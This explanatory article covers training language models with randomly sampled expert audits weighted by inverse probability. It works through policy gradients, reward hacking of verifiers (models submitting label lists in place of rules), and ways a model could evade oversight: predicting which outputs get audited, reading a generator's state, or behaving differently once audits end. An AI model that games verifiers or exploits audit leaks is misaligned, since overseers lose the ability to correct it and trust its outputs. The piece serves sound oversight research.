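# Random expert audits of model outputs as a training signal

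## How a judgment of an output becomes a training update

Random expert audits are a proposed way to train an AI model that produces far more work than experts can check. The trainer selects a small share of the model's outputs at random and has an expert judge each one. The trainer then divides the feedback on each judged output by the probability that the output was selected (inverse-probability weighting), so that on average it stands in for the missing feedback on the rest. Whether this can work depends on how the training procedure uses the expert's judgments.

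Reinforcement learning turns judgments of a model's outputs into training updates. A language model answers a prompt by sampling tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time, from probabilities it computes with its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. The model is therefore a *policy*, meaning that it gives a probability distribution over possible outputs for each input. This is usually written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the output and $\theta$ is the parameters. A person or a program gives each sampled output a number, the *reward*, and training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the average reward. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

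### The policy gradient

There is an apparent obstacle. The reward attaches to a finished piece of text, and nobody can differentiate an expert's opinion with respect to a model's parameters. Fortunately nobody has to. The average reward on a prompt is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y),$$

and the parameters enter only through the probabilities. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is

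$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The factor $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes output $y$ more likely. The *policy gradient* is the average of these directions, each multiplied by the reward its output earned. The average is over outputs that the policy itself produces, so the trainer can estimate it by sampling outputs, scoring them and averaging the reward-weighted directions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) aptly describes REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, as "reward-weighted maximum likelihood", because it makes the sampled outputs more likely, especially those with high rewards. An output's probability is a product over its tokens, so taking the logarithm splits the gradient into a sum with one term per token, as the textbook *Reinforcement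 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives.

Take one prompt with two possible outputs: A, which is right and earns 1, and B, which is wrong and earns 0. Let a single parameter set the probability of A through the logistic function, $\pi(A) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and suppose that the policy currently produces A 20% of the time. For this function the gradient of $\log \pi(A)$ is $1 - \pi(A) = 0.8$, and the gradient of $\log \pi(B)$ is $-\pi(A) = -0.2$. The policy gradient is therefore

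$$0.2 \times 1 \times 0.8 \;+\; 0.8 \times 0 \times (-0.2) = 0.16.$$

Differentiating the average reward directly gives the same result, since the average reward here is $\pi(A)$ and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $\pi(A)(1-\pi(A)) = 0.16$. Adding 0.16 to $\theta$ raises the probability of A from 20% to about 22.7%.

A single sample, though, gives 0.8 if A is drawn and 0 if B is drawn, so the estimate varies around its average of 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.32.

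### Baselines, advantages and groups

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, consider this noise a significant drawback of plain REINFORCE. The standard remedy is to subtract a number, called the *baseline*, from every reward before multiplying by $\nabla \log \pi$. This leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on which output the policy drew. Probabilities always sum to one, so whatever makes A more likely makes B less likely by the same amount, and $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero over the policy's outputs. In the example, the average is $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times (-0.2) = 0$, which stays zero when multiplied by any baseline.

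With the baseline set to 0.2, the average reward, a draw of A gives $(1 - 0.2) \times 0.8 = 0.64$, and a draw of B gives $(0 - 0.2) \times (-0.2) = 0.04$. The average is still 0.16, but the standard deviation falls from 0.32 to 0.24. Reward minus baseline is called the *advantage*, and it determines how strongly training reinforces an output. Without the baseline, a draw of B earned zero reward and left the policy unchanged. Now B has an advantage of −0.2, so drawing it makes the policy less likely to produce B again.

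(A bad baseline adds noise: a value of 2 gives the same average with a standard deviation of 0.48. Xu and Ding call the expected reward the choice that minimizes variance, which is not exactly true, since in this example a baseline of 0.8 would remove the noise altogether. But the expected reward is a sensible target, and a trainer can estimate it.)

Methods differ mostly in how they make that estimate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not need this second network. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. If one of four outputs is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, the average is 0.25, and the advantages are 0.75 for the right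 output and −0.25 for each of the others. Every token in an output receives that output's advantage. GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step called group normalization.

Strictly speaking, the group average breaks the rule about baselines because it includes each output's own reward. Before the division, this does little harm. With $G$ outputs in a group, it multiplies the average gradient by $(G-1)/G$ and leaves its direction unchanged. Xu and Ding stress a more practical weakness. If all the outputs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the trainer has spent resources on the outputs and gets no update from them.

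### Where rewards come from

A training run needs more ratings than people can supply, so trainers often use a *reward model*, a network that learns from earlier judgments to predict the score of a new output. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes reward models that learn from human feedback and others that learn from AI feedback. For example, the helpfulness reward model in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) learned from 66,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, made by an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3.

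A second option is to have a language model grade each output as it is produced. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model that searches for sources and writes long answers, and it gives the grader a rubric for each question. The grader scores each item 0, 0.5 or 1, and the reward combines the scores according to the items' weights.

A program can judge outputs when a task has a checkable result. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, by checking its final answers in mathematics against known solutions and running its code against test cases. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and call the checking program a verifier. DeepSeek-AI did not use reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs.

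Reward models, graders and tests score every output automatically and are inexpensive enough to run millions of times.

### Accepted errors

A cheap judge passes some outputs that an expert would fail. For example, code can pass every available test and still break on an input that the tests omit. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) call such an output an *accepted error*, or a hack. They point out that RLVR maximizes the probability of acceptance, so correct outputs and accepted errors count equally.

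In a second example, a prompt has three possible outputs, each with its own adjustable score that sets its probability. The policy produces the correct output 10% of the time, an accepted error 30% of the time and a rejected output 60% of the time. The average reward is 0.4, so both accepted outputs have an advantage of 0.6. For a policy of this form, the gradient on each score is the output's probability times its advantage, which gives 0.06 for the correct output, 0.18 for the accepted error and −0.24 for the rejected one. The error's gradient is three times the correct output's because the policy produces the error three times as often, so the error becomes more likely relative to the correct output with each step.

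In real models, all outputs share the same parameters, so training toward correct answers may make errors more or less likely. Moya and colleagues derive the general condition under which errors' share of accepted outputs grows. In their simulation, the result depended heavily on that share at the start. When it was 10%, correctness rose along with reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout the simulation.

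*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) documents a case in a language model. Each task describes a set of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and the model has to write a logical rule that separates the two, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checks only whether the rule gives each train its correct label, so the model can pass by submitting a list ("train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound") that contains no rule.

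To catch these lists, the researchers built a stricter verifier that renames the trains and cars and runs the same submission again, so that only a real rule still works. They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, for about 500 steps each, one with the loose verifier and one with the strict verifier. In the loose run, the two verifiers' scores rose together until around step 250. After that, the loose score kept climbing while the strict score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the strict run, the gap stayed near zero.

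This is good evidence that a flawed judge can by itself produce the behaviour, since nothing else differed between the runs. But it comes from only one pair of runs, with a small model on one family of puzzles. Results were more mixed in the same paper's survey of finished models. GPT-5 nano submitted shortcuts on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks and solved only 3% of them properly, while two Olmo 3 models also trained with RLVR submitted no shortcuts on any task.

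Researchers disagree about how far such cases generalize. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts in the literature. The first holds that RLVR tolerates verifier noise of up to 20%, and that any hacking comes from the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning. The second holds that RLVR amplifies hacking, even from a trace. The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because a judge's random mistakes tend to average out, whereas a mistake that the policy can provoke at will, as in the trains case, is rewarded every time.

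### The price of an expert's verdict

Helff and colleagues could repair their verifier because the puzzles are formal. The renaming trick doesn't work for a legal brief or a change to a large code base, so the stricter judge there is a person who knows the field. The trainer also can't find the errors by studying the cheap judge's verdicts more closely. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete training record of prompts, outputs and verdicts has the same distribution whether or not some of the accepted outputs are errors, so finding the errors requires information from outside that record.

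Having experts judge every output in a training run is expensive. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 outputs for each of 32 questions at every step and ran 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million outputs in total. An expert who spent ten minutes on each would need roughly 890,000 hours, or about 440 working years. At $50 an hour, that comes to about $44 million, for a run whose computing cost DeepSeek-AI puts at $202,000. The run also lasted only about 198 hours, so more than seven outputs had to be judged every second. The total is only a rough guide, because a short sum takes less than ten minutes to check and a long piece of software takes far more, but no plausible adjustment would make judging every output affordable.

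Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that the more central difficulty in overseeing AI systems is that people could assess any particular action given enough time, but don't have that time for every action. He thinks this situation will be more common than the one that discussions of oversight tend to picture, in which a very powerful AI takes actions with subtle properties that no human could understand. Suppose that an AI system fixes a bug and submits the change. A reviewer can read the code, study the tests and go through the record of what the system did to work out whether the fix is good or has introduced a vulnerability. This might take a day, so it isn't feasible for every change.

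On this view, oversight is limited by the budget per action, which determines how subtle a flaw the overseers can catch and will never come close to the budget of the whole project. Shlegeris grants that the distinction no longer holds for actions so subtle that overseers could not judge them even with the whole budget. He expects such actions to be rare among the first highly consequential systems because he thinks those systems will not be much smarter than people. The case for expert audits depends on this forecast, because an audit is useful only if the expert can reach the right verdict when given the time.

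Suppose experts can properly judge a few outputs, perhaps one in a hundred or one in a thousand. The policy gradient is an average over everything the policy produces. Can verdicts on those few outputs train the model on all of them?

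## The proposal to judge a random few outputs after they are produced

Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in computer science at UC Berkeley, argued in a series of essays in the mid-2010s that judging a few of a system's outputs can train it on all of them, provided the outputs are picked at random and the system can't predict which ones. The first version of the idea was about predicting people rather than about rewards.

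### A person whom the system almost never consults

*Human in counterfactual loop*, on the website Arbital, describes three familiar ways to run an autonomous system, such as one that trades assets or operates heavy machinery: it can run unsupervised, do what a person tells it to do, or act while a person watches and overrides it if necessary. Christiano adds a fourth, in which the system flips a coin whenever it needs feedback on a decision. It consults a person only if the coin comes up heads, which happens with a small probability, say 0.001%, and the person may answer long after the decision. Whether or not it consults anyone, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin came up heads.

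At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions a day consults someone about ten times a day, which leaves more time for each consultation. Suppose that a company has an average of six seconds of expert time per output. An expert can't judge a legal brief in six seconds, but an expert who reviews only one output in a thousand can spend 100 minutes on each. Shlegeris identified the budget per action as the limit on oversight, and this makes that budget a thousand times larger for the actions reviewed. Christiano told Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, that a good evaluation might take several hours for a decision that a machine made in one second. He compared the evaluator to an amateur chess player who can't make sense of a stronger player's move in a few minutes but can in a few hours.

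Christiano gives two reasons to consult people even if the system acts on predictions. First, people who step in very rarely forget what they are supposed to do. This is a weak constraint, since one person can review a few decisions a day from a warehouse of thousands of machines. Second, the predictor needs examples. A sophisticated system might need very few, because it can draw on other things it knows about people. Someone who has heard "please be careful with those boxes" doesn't need to see a box dropped to know that the speaker would object. A weak system may have to consult its overseer regularly.

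Christiano argues that if the predictor is good, any failure is either a prediction error or a failure that would also have happened with the person in charge. If the predictor is weak, the system will make mistakes that a person would have caught, but those mistakes won't come from the system having different goals from the person's. This last claim assumes that the system's goal really is to predict the person's answer, which its training has to ensure.

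### Counterfactual oversight and its guarantee

In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano presents the scheme as a strict form of what machine-learning engineers already do. They usually collect examples, label them, train a system and release it. The system can then fail because the world has changed since the examples were collected, or because it learned a coincidence in them that doesn't hold elsewhere. Engineers respond by collecting more examples after release and by making them resemble the cases the system handles. At the limit of this practice, the examples would be a random subset of those cases, and training would never stop.

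Christiano calls this limit *counterfactual oversight*. An evaluator labels a random subset of the system's decisions, chosen only after the system has made them, and the system learns from the labels as they arrive. Any decision might therefore become a training example. Christiano concludes that if the system can't predict the selection, the cases it trains on can't differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that behaves well on the training cases must also behave well on the others.

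The reasoning takes one line of probability. Let $c$ stand for everything the model has to go on when it produces an output: the prompt, the time of day, the results of its tools. Let $y$ be the output, and let $A = 1$ if an expert audits it. If the chance of an audit is $p$ whatever $c$ and $y$ are, then

$$P(c, y \mid A = 1) = \frac{P(A = 1 \mid c, y)\, P(c, y)}{P(A = 1)} = \frac{p\, P(c, y)}{p} = P(c, y).$$

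The same calculation with $1-p$ gives the same answer for unaudited outputs. If 3% of all outputs contain a hidden flaw, the expected share among audited outputs is also 3%. The expected shares for audited and all outputs also match within categories such as outputs written at night, outputs in French or outputs about tax law. A model that tried to be careful only on audited outputs would have no information about which ones those would be.

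A second benefit is that each audit tests the model before it is used for training. A network can memorize its training examples and still fail on new ones, so researchers normally hold back a separate set of cases for testing. Here the audited outputs serve that purpose, because the model produces each one before it has trained on any verdict about it.

The guarantee is only that the model behaves the same way whether or not an output is audited, so it would hold just as well for a model that behaves badly everywhere. It also concerns what the evaluator would approve of. Christiano describes the learner as trying to do what the evaluator would rate highly, whereas most researchers would describe it as trying to solve the underlying problem with some help from the evaluator. He notes that the wording makes no technical difference, but his version makes clear that the guarantee extends the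 expert's judgment from audited outputs to unaudited ones, whether or not that judgment is right.

### When the model can tell which outputs count

Suppose a company trains a coding model on tasks that arrive evenly around the clock, and scores every output with the available tests. Experts audit 1% of the outputs and replace the test score with their own, but they draw only from outputs finished between nine and five on weekdays. Those hours make up 40 of the 168 in a week, so the audit rate is about 4.2% during them and zero the rest of the time. The model can read the time from the logs it works with.

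During office hours, the experts' verdicts push against accepted errors. At night nothing does, and the tests go on rewarding them. If training ends with accepted errors in 2% of the daytime outputs and 40% of the others, the audits will report a failure rate of 2%, while the true rate is 31%. The model doesn't have to scheme for this to happen. It only has to pick up on a clock that is relevant to its reward, as it would pick up on anything else in the prompt. (It might not. The same parameters produce the daytime and the night-time code, so the daytime lessons may carry over. But that would be luck, and the point of the random draw was to avoid relying on luck.)

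Experts can keep office hours as long as outputs from all hours are eligible for review. Every output goes into a queue, and each morning a program randomly selects a few from everything the model finished since the previous morning. Because the selection happens afterward, there is no decision for the model to detect while it writes the code.

The draw doesn't strictly have to come after the output. In the counterfactual loop, the coin flip comes first, and Christiano asks only that the predictor be unable to foresee the result. A coin flipped in advance and kept secret also satisfies the equation above. Drawing afterwards removes one way the result could leak, but it doesn't help if the model can predict the draw, for instance because the program always takes every hundredth output.

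The chance of an audit can also vary between outputs. If experts audit 2% of daytime outputs and 0.5% of the others, the audited outputs are not a representative sample, but the trainer knows both rates and can weight the verdicts to compensate. Weighting cannot correct for outputs that have no chance of being audited, because there are no verdicts on them to weight.

Leaks are harder to deal with when they depend on the output itself. Suppose the draw is perfectly random, but experts quietly skip any output too long to review in a day. If failing an audit reduces reward and being skipped does not, training will tend to make bad outputs longer, since the policy controls their length. The company can require experts to finish every audit they draw, or it can count an unfinished audit as a failure, which would also discourage good long outputs.

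Christiano thinks the whole arrangement is more than most projects need, and he would be surprised if researchers ever had to use a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose their training cases. He wanted a nearly perfectly robust solution that takes relatively few resources, so that he could reason about extreme cases and then see what is lost by using a less demanding substitute. His view seems right for a model that only writes answers. An ordinary generator that runs outside the model's reach is unpredictable enough, and the office-hours case shows that careless procedure is a more likely source of leaks than weak mathematics. His view is harder to accept for an agent that can read files on the machines that run its own training, because one of those files might contain the generator's state. Christiano also observes that every form of oversight depends on the system's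 cooperation, since a capable enough system would have many opportunities to exclude people.

The remaining premise is that audits and training continue. The equation compares audited and unaudited outputs from the same model over the same period, so it doesn't connect this year's audits with next year's outputs. If the company stops auditing when it releases the model, release becomes a visible difference between outputs that can be audited and outputs that can't.

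Dai (2019) points out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that, even under continuous audits, a model built with current techniques might behave very badly while it is still adjusting to a change in conditions. Dai also lists a deeper worry, known as the problem of inner alignment, that training may not produce a model that aims at a good score on the current case. A model with some other aim might earn good verdicts while the audits last and then behave differently once it can tell that they have ended. The guarantee doesn't exclude such a model, because during the audits it behaves the same on audited and unaudited outputs.

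Dai was writing about a system that only answers questions, which has a protection that expert audits lack. People produce the correct answer without seeing the system's, and a program then measures the distance between the two, so the system's answer can't influence the label. An auditor, by contrast, reads the output to judge it, so an output can earn a good verdict by being persuasive. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that even the simple distance measure runs on a physical machine, which a capable system might tamper with. Christiano replied that gradient descent doesn't optimize for tampering and that the risk is an inner alignment problem. If he is right, random selection can't remove that risk, which needs a separate solution.

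### Rewards on a fraction of episodes

In May 2016 Christiano applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in an essay on what he called *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, gives the fullest published treatment. One of its five research problems is an objective that takes too much work to evaluate often. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot that ought to maximize how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. A quicker check might look only for visible dirt, and the robot can pass it by hiding the mess.

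In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its episodes (complete attempts at the task) or of the steps within them. Researchers still measure its performance by the reward on all of them. Amodei and colleagues distinguish two main variants, a random one in which the agent sees a random subset of the rewards and an active one in which it selects the rewards that would teach it the most. Expert audits of randomly chosen outputs are the random variant, with each output treated as an episode.

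The paper also sets a baseline for comparison, which is to discard the episodes without a reward and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest. The paper predicts that this will be very slow. In the present proposal, dividing the feedback by a constant audit rate does nearly the same thing, because unaudited outputs contribute nothing and the division makes each audited one count for more. This corrects the size of the average update but adds no information about the unaudited outputs.

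Amodei and colleagues wanted a better agent, one that learns almost as fast as if it saw every reward. They mainly suggest filling in the missing rewards with a reward model, with some allowance for the model's uncertainty. The robot might learn that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection, and later that checking for visible dirt predicts it with even less effort. They argue that occasional true rewards would discourage the agent from exploiting such shortcuts. Hiding a mess under the rug breaks the link between the user's reaction and the real reward, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. This works only if inspections include checking under the rug and happen often enough for the agent to learn from them.

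They also proposed a first experiment: give the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and see whether the agent still learns nearly as quickly. They thought success was quite likely because the rewards in such tasks have a very simple structure. The next step would be Atari games, with the score as the reward that is hard to obtain and its display on the screen as the easily available clue. After that would come a task with a much more complex reward, ideally one that people supply directly. Training a language model to write legal briefs this way would go well beyond that last task.

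Christiano's own use for sparse rewards was in ALBA, a larger scheme that builds up a capable system in rounds. In the version outlined in a set of slides (Christiano, 2017), an expert first trains a weak agent. The expert and the agent then work together, and think for longer, to find better decisions than either would alone, and the process repeats. Each round's overseer is therefore slower and more expensive than the agent it trains. To limit this expense, the agent requests a reward only with a small probability $\varepsilon$. If an evaluation costs 50 times as much as the decision it concerns, rewarding every decision multiplies the cost of training by 51, while $\varepsilon = 1/50$ only doubles it.

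The rule limits human judging to a practical amount, but an agent may not be able to learn from so few rewards. The slides list semi-supervised learning among the "many problems to solve". Christiano had been more hopeful in the essay on counterfactual oversight, where he suggested that a sophisticated learner with sparse labels would need about as much data as a learner with no labels. He offered no experiment or proof for this conjecture about future systems. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, a critique of ALBA, objects that the scheme rests on plausibility arguments that are hard to act on, though it says counterfactual oversight seems very useful for certain problems of knowledge.

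### Blocking, measuring and choosing what to label

A company could also have experts check outputs before they take effect and stop the bad ones. In Arbital's *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, Christiano describes a hybrid in which the system holds back any answer selected for evaluation until the evaluator has finished. This protects users only from the bad answers that are selected. With an audit rate of 1%, 99% of the bad answers go out immediately. Protecting everyone would require checking every output, which brings back the six seconds per output. Training on audits lets most bad outputs take effect, including any that do irreversible harm, and aims to make future ones less likely.

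In return, the expert can wait to see what happens before judging. An evaluator who asked for a building can find out whether it serves its purpose and whether it collapses. But Christiano warns that the longer the delay, the more likely it is that a highly rated plan will compromise the evaluator, for example by installing a more agreeable evaluator. As a basic precaution, he suggests that a second AI help the evaluator check early on that the plan won't do this, and that the evaluator judge later whether the plan works.

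Random audits are more familiar as a way of measuring quality than as a way of training a model. If experts audit 300 outputs and fail six, the estimated failure rate is 2%, and the true rate probably lies between about 1% and 4%. This estimate doesn't depend on which six failed, and making it doesn't change the model. Training uses the verdicts to make the six failed outputs less likely, and relies on the model's shared parameters to make similar failures less likely too. This is much harder to do with 300 verdicts, which are enough to estimate one percentage fairly well, because training has to use them to determine how to adjust billions of parameters.

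Random selection can look wasteful when most outputs are fine. Amodei and colleagues found the active variant, which chooses the outputs to evaluate, more interesting. Christiano told Kumar that researchers could select the decisions "where getting feedback would most reduce our uncertainty". His example was a phone that sounds a calendar alert during a call. It has never done anything similar and can't predict whether the alert was welcome, so it sends the case to an evaluator.

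Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs. It is unsure about 100 of them, of which 30 are wrong, and confident about the other 9,900, of which 99 are wrong. Active selection, which audits the 100 doubtful outputs, finds 30 errors, while auditing 100 outputs at random finds one or two. But the 99 confident errors are more than three-quarters of the total, and experts using active selection would never see them, however long the audits continued. An accepted error may well be one of these, because a model that training has rewarded for a shortcut is unlikely to be unsure about it. And if the model's uncertainty decides what experts see, the model influences its own audits, which the unpredictable draw was meant to prevent.

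A trainer can combine the two by giving every output some minimum chance of an audit and doubtful ones a higher chance. Doubtful outputs are then overrepresented in the audited sample, so the trainer has to correct for this when averaging the verdicts.

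## Why checks on a few outputs can supervise all of them on average

This correction comes from survey statistics, where researchers often have to estimate a total from a sample in which some members were more likely to be selected than others. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) gives the general rule, which is to divide each sampled value by the probability of selecting it.

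Suppose that a region has ten factories with 500 workers each and 1,000 shops with four workers each. A statistics office surveys every factory but only 20 shops, which it picks at random. Each shop had a 1 in 50 chance of selection, so each sampled shop counts 50 times. The office estimates the region's workforce as

$$10 \times 500 + 20 \times 50 \times 4 = 9{,}000,$$

which is correct. Without the weights, it would conclude that the average business employs 169 people, when the true figure is about nine.

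As de Waal and Scholtus observe in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* (2023), the rule may seem obvious now, probably because statisticians use it so often. It mattered because it showed that an estimate from unequal chances can still be *unbiased*, meaning right on average over all the samples the office might have drawn. For this to hold, every chance must be known and above zero.

### From one output to the policy gradient

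With expert audits, the population is everything the model produces, and the value of each output is the reward an expert would give it. Call that reward $R$. Let $Z$ be 1 if an expert audits the output, which happens with probability $p$, and 0 otherwise. The trainer uses $(Z/p)R$ as the reward. If nobody audits the output, $R$ is unknown, but that doesn't matter because $Z$ is zero. The average over the draw is

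$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{Z}{p}R\Big] = p \times \frac{R}{p} + (1-p) \times 0 = R.$$

Only the draw is random in this calculation. The output and its reward are fixed, so the result holds for any output from any model. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), which is about measuring how well an agent performs, recommends random human audits over a panel of automatic judges for a similar reason. It notes that the validity of random audits follows from a design the evaluator controls, whereas the panel's estimate depends on a model of the judges' errors.

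To get a training update, the trainer multiplies the reward by $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction that makes the output more likely. This direction is also fixed once the policy has produced the output, so averaging over the draw and then over outputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{Z}{p}R\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

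The right-hand side is the policy gradient from auditing every output, so auditing only a few gives the same gradient on average.

Suppose a coding model can solve its tasks by an honest method or by a shortcut. An expert gives 1 to code that works and 0 to code that doesn't, and would pass 60% of the honest outputs and 20% of the shortcut outputs, so the true average rewards are 0.6 and 0.2. The trainer audits a random 5% of all outputs and divides each audited reward by 0.05. An audited success then counts as $1/0.05 = 20$, and every other output counts as 0. An honest output has a 3% chance of counting as 20, which averages 0.6, and a shortcut output has a 1% chance, which averages 0.2.

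If the model currently uses the honest method 20% of the time, 1,000 outputs look like this on average:

| | Honest method | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 200 | 800 |
| Successes under a full audit | 120 | 160 |
| Outputs that experts audit | 10 | 40 |
| Successes among audited outputs | 6 | 8 |
| Audited successes times 20 | 120 | 160 |

The shortcut has more successes in total, but only because the model uses it four times as often. Let a single parameter set the probability of the honest method through the logistic function. Each honest success then pushes the parameter up by 0.8, and each shortcut success pushes it down by 0.2. Under a full audit, the average push per output is $(120 \times 0.8 - 160 \times 0.2)/1000 = 0.064$. With audits of 50 outputs it is $(6 \times 20 \times 0.8 - 8 \times 20 \times 0.2)/1000$, which is also 0.064. The model learns to prefer the honest method.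 (A real batch would scatter around these averages, and with so few audited successes the scatter is large.)

The trainer can still subtract a baseline, here the average reward of 0.28. If the weight of 20 multiplies the advantage, an audited success counts as $20 \times 0.72 = 14.4$ and an audited failure counts as $20 \times (-0.28) = -5.6$. An unaudited output counts as zero rather than as a failure, so it doesn't change the model. The average gradient is again 0.064.

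In a typical batch, 950 of the 1,000 outputs get no feedback. The audits supervise them only in the sense that each audited output represents itself and 19 others that the expert was equally likely to draw. This is enough because training changes the model's tendency to produce certain kinds of output, which doesn't require a verdict on each one.

### Five premises

The equality between a few audits and a full audit depends on these premises:

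1. Every output that the policy can produce has a positive chance of an audit, and the trainer knows that chance.
2. The draw doesn't depend on the verdict that the expert has yet to give.
3. The expert's verdict is right.
4. The update is linear in the reward, so a reward of 20 moves the parameters 20 times as far as a reward of 1.
5. The average is what we care about.

A trainer who is wrong about the chance of an audit uses the wrong weight. Suppose honest outputs are longer, and experts abandon three-quarters of the audits they start on them. The audit rate for honest outputs then falls from 5% to 1.25%. If the trainer still multiplies by 20, the honest method's average reward is $0.0125 \times 0.6 \times 20 = 0.15$, less than the shortcut's 0.2. The model learns to prefer the shortcut, even though every verdict is correct.

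The office-hours case showed why every output needs some chance of being audited. The only exception is an output whose verdict the trainer already knows. Moya and colleagues use inverse-probability weighting to estimate which parameter changes would make accepted errors less likely, and they audit only outputs that the verifier accepts. This is safe under their assumption that the verifier never rejects correct work. If it sometimes does, perhaps because of an unusual format, training will keep discouraging that work and no audit will reveal the mistake. The requirement also applies to outputs that the policy can produce but rarely does yet. If a model drifts during training into a programming language that none of the experts can read, they can't audit its outputs.

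The probability of auditing an output may depend on anything the trainer can see before the audit. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), the decision to request an audit depends on the case and its automatic score, and weighting each audit by the inverse of its probability corrects for the selection. The probability can also depend on user complaints. Suppose 300 of 1,000 outputs are bad and users complain about 40 of those. The company audits all 40, with a weight of 1, and a random 5% of the other 960, with a weight of 20. On average, the 48 random audits find 13 bad outputs, so the estimate is $40 + 13 \times 20 = 300$. Without the weights, the estimate would be that 60% of outputs are bad, because 53 of the 88 audited ones are. But if reviewers skim the outputs and send whatever seems wrong to them for audit, the selection depends on their first impressions, and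 nobody knows the probabilities needed to compute the weights.

The weighting also extends the experts' mistakes to unaudited outputs, so a wrong pass counts 20 times. The equality also depends on the training software keeping the parameter update linear in the reward. Training software usually rescales or clips large numbers somewhere between the two, and *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that group normalization, for example, breaks the equality.

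The last premise matters because a company trains its model once, with one sequence of draws, and may care more about a single disaster than about the average output. Also, the average update from random audits equals the full-audit update only for one update to a given policy. Two runs that audit different outputs have slightly different policies after the first update, and each later update averages over the outputs of that run's own policy. Even if every update is unbiased, training may not end up, on average, where a full audit would have taken it.

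### When dividing by the audit rate matters

When the audit rate is constant and there is no other reward, dividing by the audit rate only scales the whole update. The trainer could get the same result by dropping the unaudited outputs and changing the learning rate, the number by which training multiplies the gradient before adding it to the parameters. Likewise, in survey statistics, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate reduces to the sample average times the population size when every member of the population has an equal chance of selection, as the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* notes.

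A trainer who wanted only to improve the model could generate 50 outputs instead of 1,000, have experts judge all 50, and get an equally good update. The other 950 are worth producing only if someone will use them, as when the model is already deployed, or if a cheap judge can get some information from them.

The division matters when the audit rate varies. Suppose shortcut outputs often look suspicious, so the trainer audits 20% of them but only 5% of honest outputs. If the trainer gives a reward of 1 for each audited success, an honest output earns $0.05 \times 0.6 = 0.03$ on average and a shortcut output earns $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. The extra audits make shortcuts more rewarding than honest outputs, because only audited outputs can earn a reward. Dividing each success by its own audit rate (a weight of 20 for honest outputs and 5 for shortcuts) restores the averages to 0.6 and 0.2.

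If the expert had given −1 for a failure instead of 0, the unweighted averages would have been 0.01 for the honest method and −0.12 for the shortcut, and training would have favored the honest method. So without the weights, the result depends on the arbitrary choice of which outcome gets a reward of zero. The weights remove this dependence because adding a constant to every reward then has no effect on the average gradient.

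The division also matters when every output already has a cheap reward. Suppose that the automatic tests pass 70% of the honest outputs and 90% of the shortcut outputs, including everything the expert would pass. Training on the tests alone favours the shortcut. The obvious way to use audits is to replace the test score with the expert's verdict whenever there is one. At an audit rate of 5%, this lowers the honest method's average only from 0.7 to 0.695 and the shortcut's from 0.9 to 0.865, so the shortcut still wins easily. A higher learning rate wouldn't help, since it would amplify the tests' influence as well. The trainer instead has to divide the difference between the two judgments by the audit rate:

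$$\text{reward} = \text{test score} + \frac{Z}{p}\,(\text{expert's reward} - \text{test score}).$$

The averages are now $0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6$ and $0.9 - 0.7 = 0.2$, as they should be. A shortcut output that passes the tests and then fails an audit gets a reward of $1 + 20 \times (0 - 1) = -19$.

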